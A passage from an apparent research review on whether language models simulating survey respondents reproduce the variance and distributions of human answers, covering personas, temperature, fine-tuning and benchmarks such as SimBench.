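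| Dataset | People | Questions | Model | Median ratio of spreads | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, 18 studies | 1,728 | 133 | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a general survey | 2,057 | 49 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, experiments | 55,751 | 556 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| ANES, a political survey | 4,256 | 4 | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% |

In three datasets, the model's answers varied only about half to two thirds as much as people's. In the fourth, they varied about as much as people's, but that dataset has only four questions and used the oldest model, so we can't tell whether the small number of questions or the model explains the match.

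The Megastudy used a temperature of 0, so the spread in the model's answers comes from differences between personas, not from repeated sampling. The answers are point predictions, and good point predictions should vary less than outcomes. GPT-4.1's answers have a correlation of about 0.21 with people's deviations from the average. Ideal point predictions with that correlation would have about 21% of the human spread. The model's answers have 63%, which is too little to represent a population and too much for good predictions of individuals. Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than the model in all four datasets.

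Random fluctuation doesn't explain most of the model's errors about individuals. When people in the Twin-2K-500 survey answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation between them persisted.

Ahn and colleagues also tested several remedies. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation in the Megastudy. Demographic details raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4%. Step-by-step reasoning, a higher temperature and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human answers made the spread more realistic, increasing the ratio of spreads from 0.63 to 0.93, but the predictive distribution was still poor because its center was wrong. The average error in a question's mean rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points, and the model captured less of what distinguishes one person's answers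 from another's.

Other studies sampled models repeatedly. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine business experiments, on tasks such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions, with as many simulated answers as the human studies had. Models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3 mostly reproduced the original effects. But their answers were often spread differently from the human ones, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match the human answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Tuning the temperature and related settings helped more consistently, though a researcher needs human answers to choose the best settings.

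Raising the temperature does little to restore alternatives that have almost no probability. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's abilities from short descriptions. For sentences with "only", it gave the maximum rating every time at a temperature of 1, and on a subset of items its ratings barely changed at temperatures up to 2. If one answer has a probability of 99.9999% and there is only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that probability only to 99.9%.

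The effect of raising the temperature depends on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) counted the different words that people and models gave as associations with a cue word. People gave 38.4 on average. At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 14.5, Llama 6.8 and Qwen 1.4. At a temperature of 2, the models gave 33.8, 27.5 and 2.6, respectively. Mistral came close to the human count, but its words may not be the same as people's or equally common.

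A review, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), found nine papers that compared the variance of LLM simulations with that of people, and two reported a similar level. Neither the type of persona nor the temperature explained the difference.

Models do better when asked to describe a whole group. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a model estimated what share of a group would choose each answer in a large US political survey. The standard deviations of these estimates were close to the human ones, on average 0.042 too large on a scale from 0 to 1. When people strongly agreed with each other, however, simulating individuals was more accurate, even though it produced no variance.

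Asking a model for percentages doesn't guarantee a good distribution, though. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers. A model scored 0 if it gave every option equal probability and 100 if it matched the distribution of people's answers exactly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Later training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people disagreed most.

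The correlation between human disagreement and this change was −0.94, but it applies to averages over groups of questions, which hide much of the variation between individual questions. Hu and colleagues also took base models' distributions from token probabilities but asked the other models to state percentages, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of how the distributions were obtained. In a study of instant noodle purchases in Korea, *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a harder baseline than equal probabilities. For the number of packs bought, no model beat a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every experimental condition.

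Even accurate percentages for each question don't show which combinations of answers individual people would give, just as separate forecasts for each day don't determine the distribution of a weekly total. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated respondents failed to reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different questions. In another study it cites, a Gaussian copula, which uses no language model, matched the best simulated respondents.
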